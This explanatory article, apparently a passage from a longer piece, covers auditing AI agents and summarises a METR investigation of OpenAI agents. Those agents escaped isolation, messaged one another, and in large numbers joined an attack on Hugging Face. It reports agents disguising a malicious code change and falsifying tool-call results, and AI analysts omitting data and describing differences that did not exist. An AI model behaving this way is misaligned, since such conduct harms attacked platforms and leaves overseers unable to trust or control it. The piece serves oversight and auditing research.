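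The model's sources also matter. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents as a financial auditor would, with records from outside parties at the top and an agent's own explanation at the bottom. In their fictional example, an agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. A summary based on the agent's books would repeat the wrong number, even if it cited them accurately. The researchers propose an auditing agent that works only from records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement. A person would still need to test whether it had chosen the right records.

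### Reading 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how outsiders tried to work out what had happened. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word pieces long.

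The transcripts resembled a nested view, with one branch per agent, and the board collected the messages that passed between agents. The investigators needed both, because the messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense unless the reader knew what the writer was doing, and each transcript showed only one agent's side. They therefore relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

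This tracing also showed whether any transcripts were missing. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more in the final set of transcripts. Results had been much worse for an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI's own larger check found that that set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could not have measured this gap by reading the transcripts, however carefully, without comparing them with the board.

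Putting events in order took more work, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours off. They needed these estimates to place different agents' actions on one timeline, which a flat log would have provided from the start.

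The investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model explained each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read many messages themselves, but only in selected parts of the transcripts.

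Several findings depended on more than one agent's record:

- The agent that started the main board believed that others had discovered messaging independently. Their transcripts showed that they had found the board after it posted there.
- Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received tasks that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. An agent that received its task through an intermediary might not have known where it began.
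- One agent warned others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. The transcripts showed that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

The AI agents that did the analysis often managed large trees of sub-agents, and they produced well over a thousand pages of reports. METR found the reports hard to understand and check, and the reports often failed to highlight what mattered most. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

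A second AI opinion was not a dependable check. One report did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a harmless one. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first report might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

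In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had falsified the result of a tool call, mostly as small and obvious tests. An early search for deception missed this, but a later search specifically for altered transcripts found it. Citations can't protect an auditor from this, because the cited passage really is in the record. She would need a second source that the agent could not alter.

METR expects the analysis to contain other errors that nobody has caught. It believes that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes the AI agents made, but people could not have read this much material in the time available.
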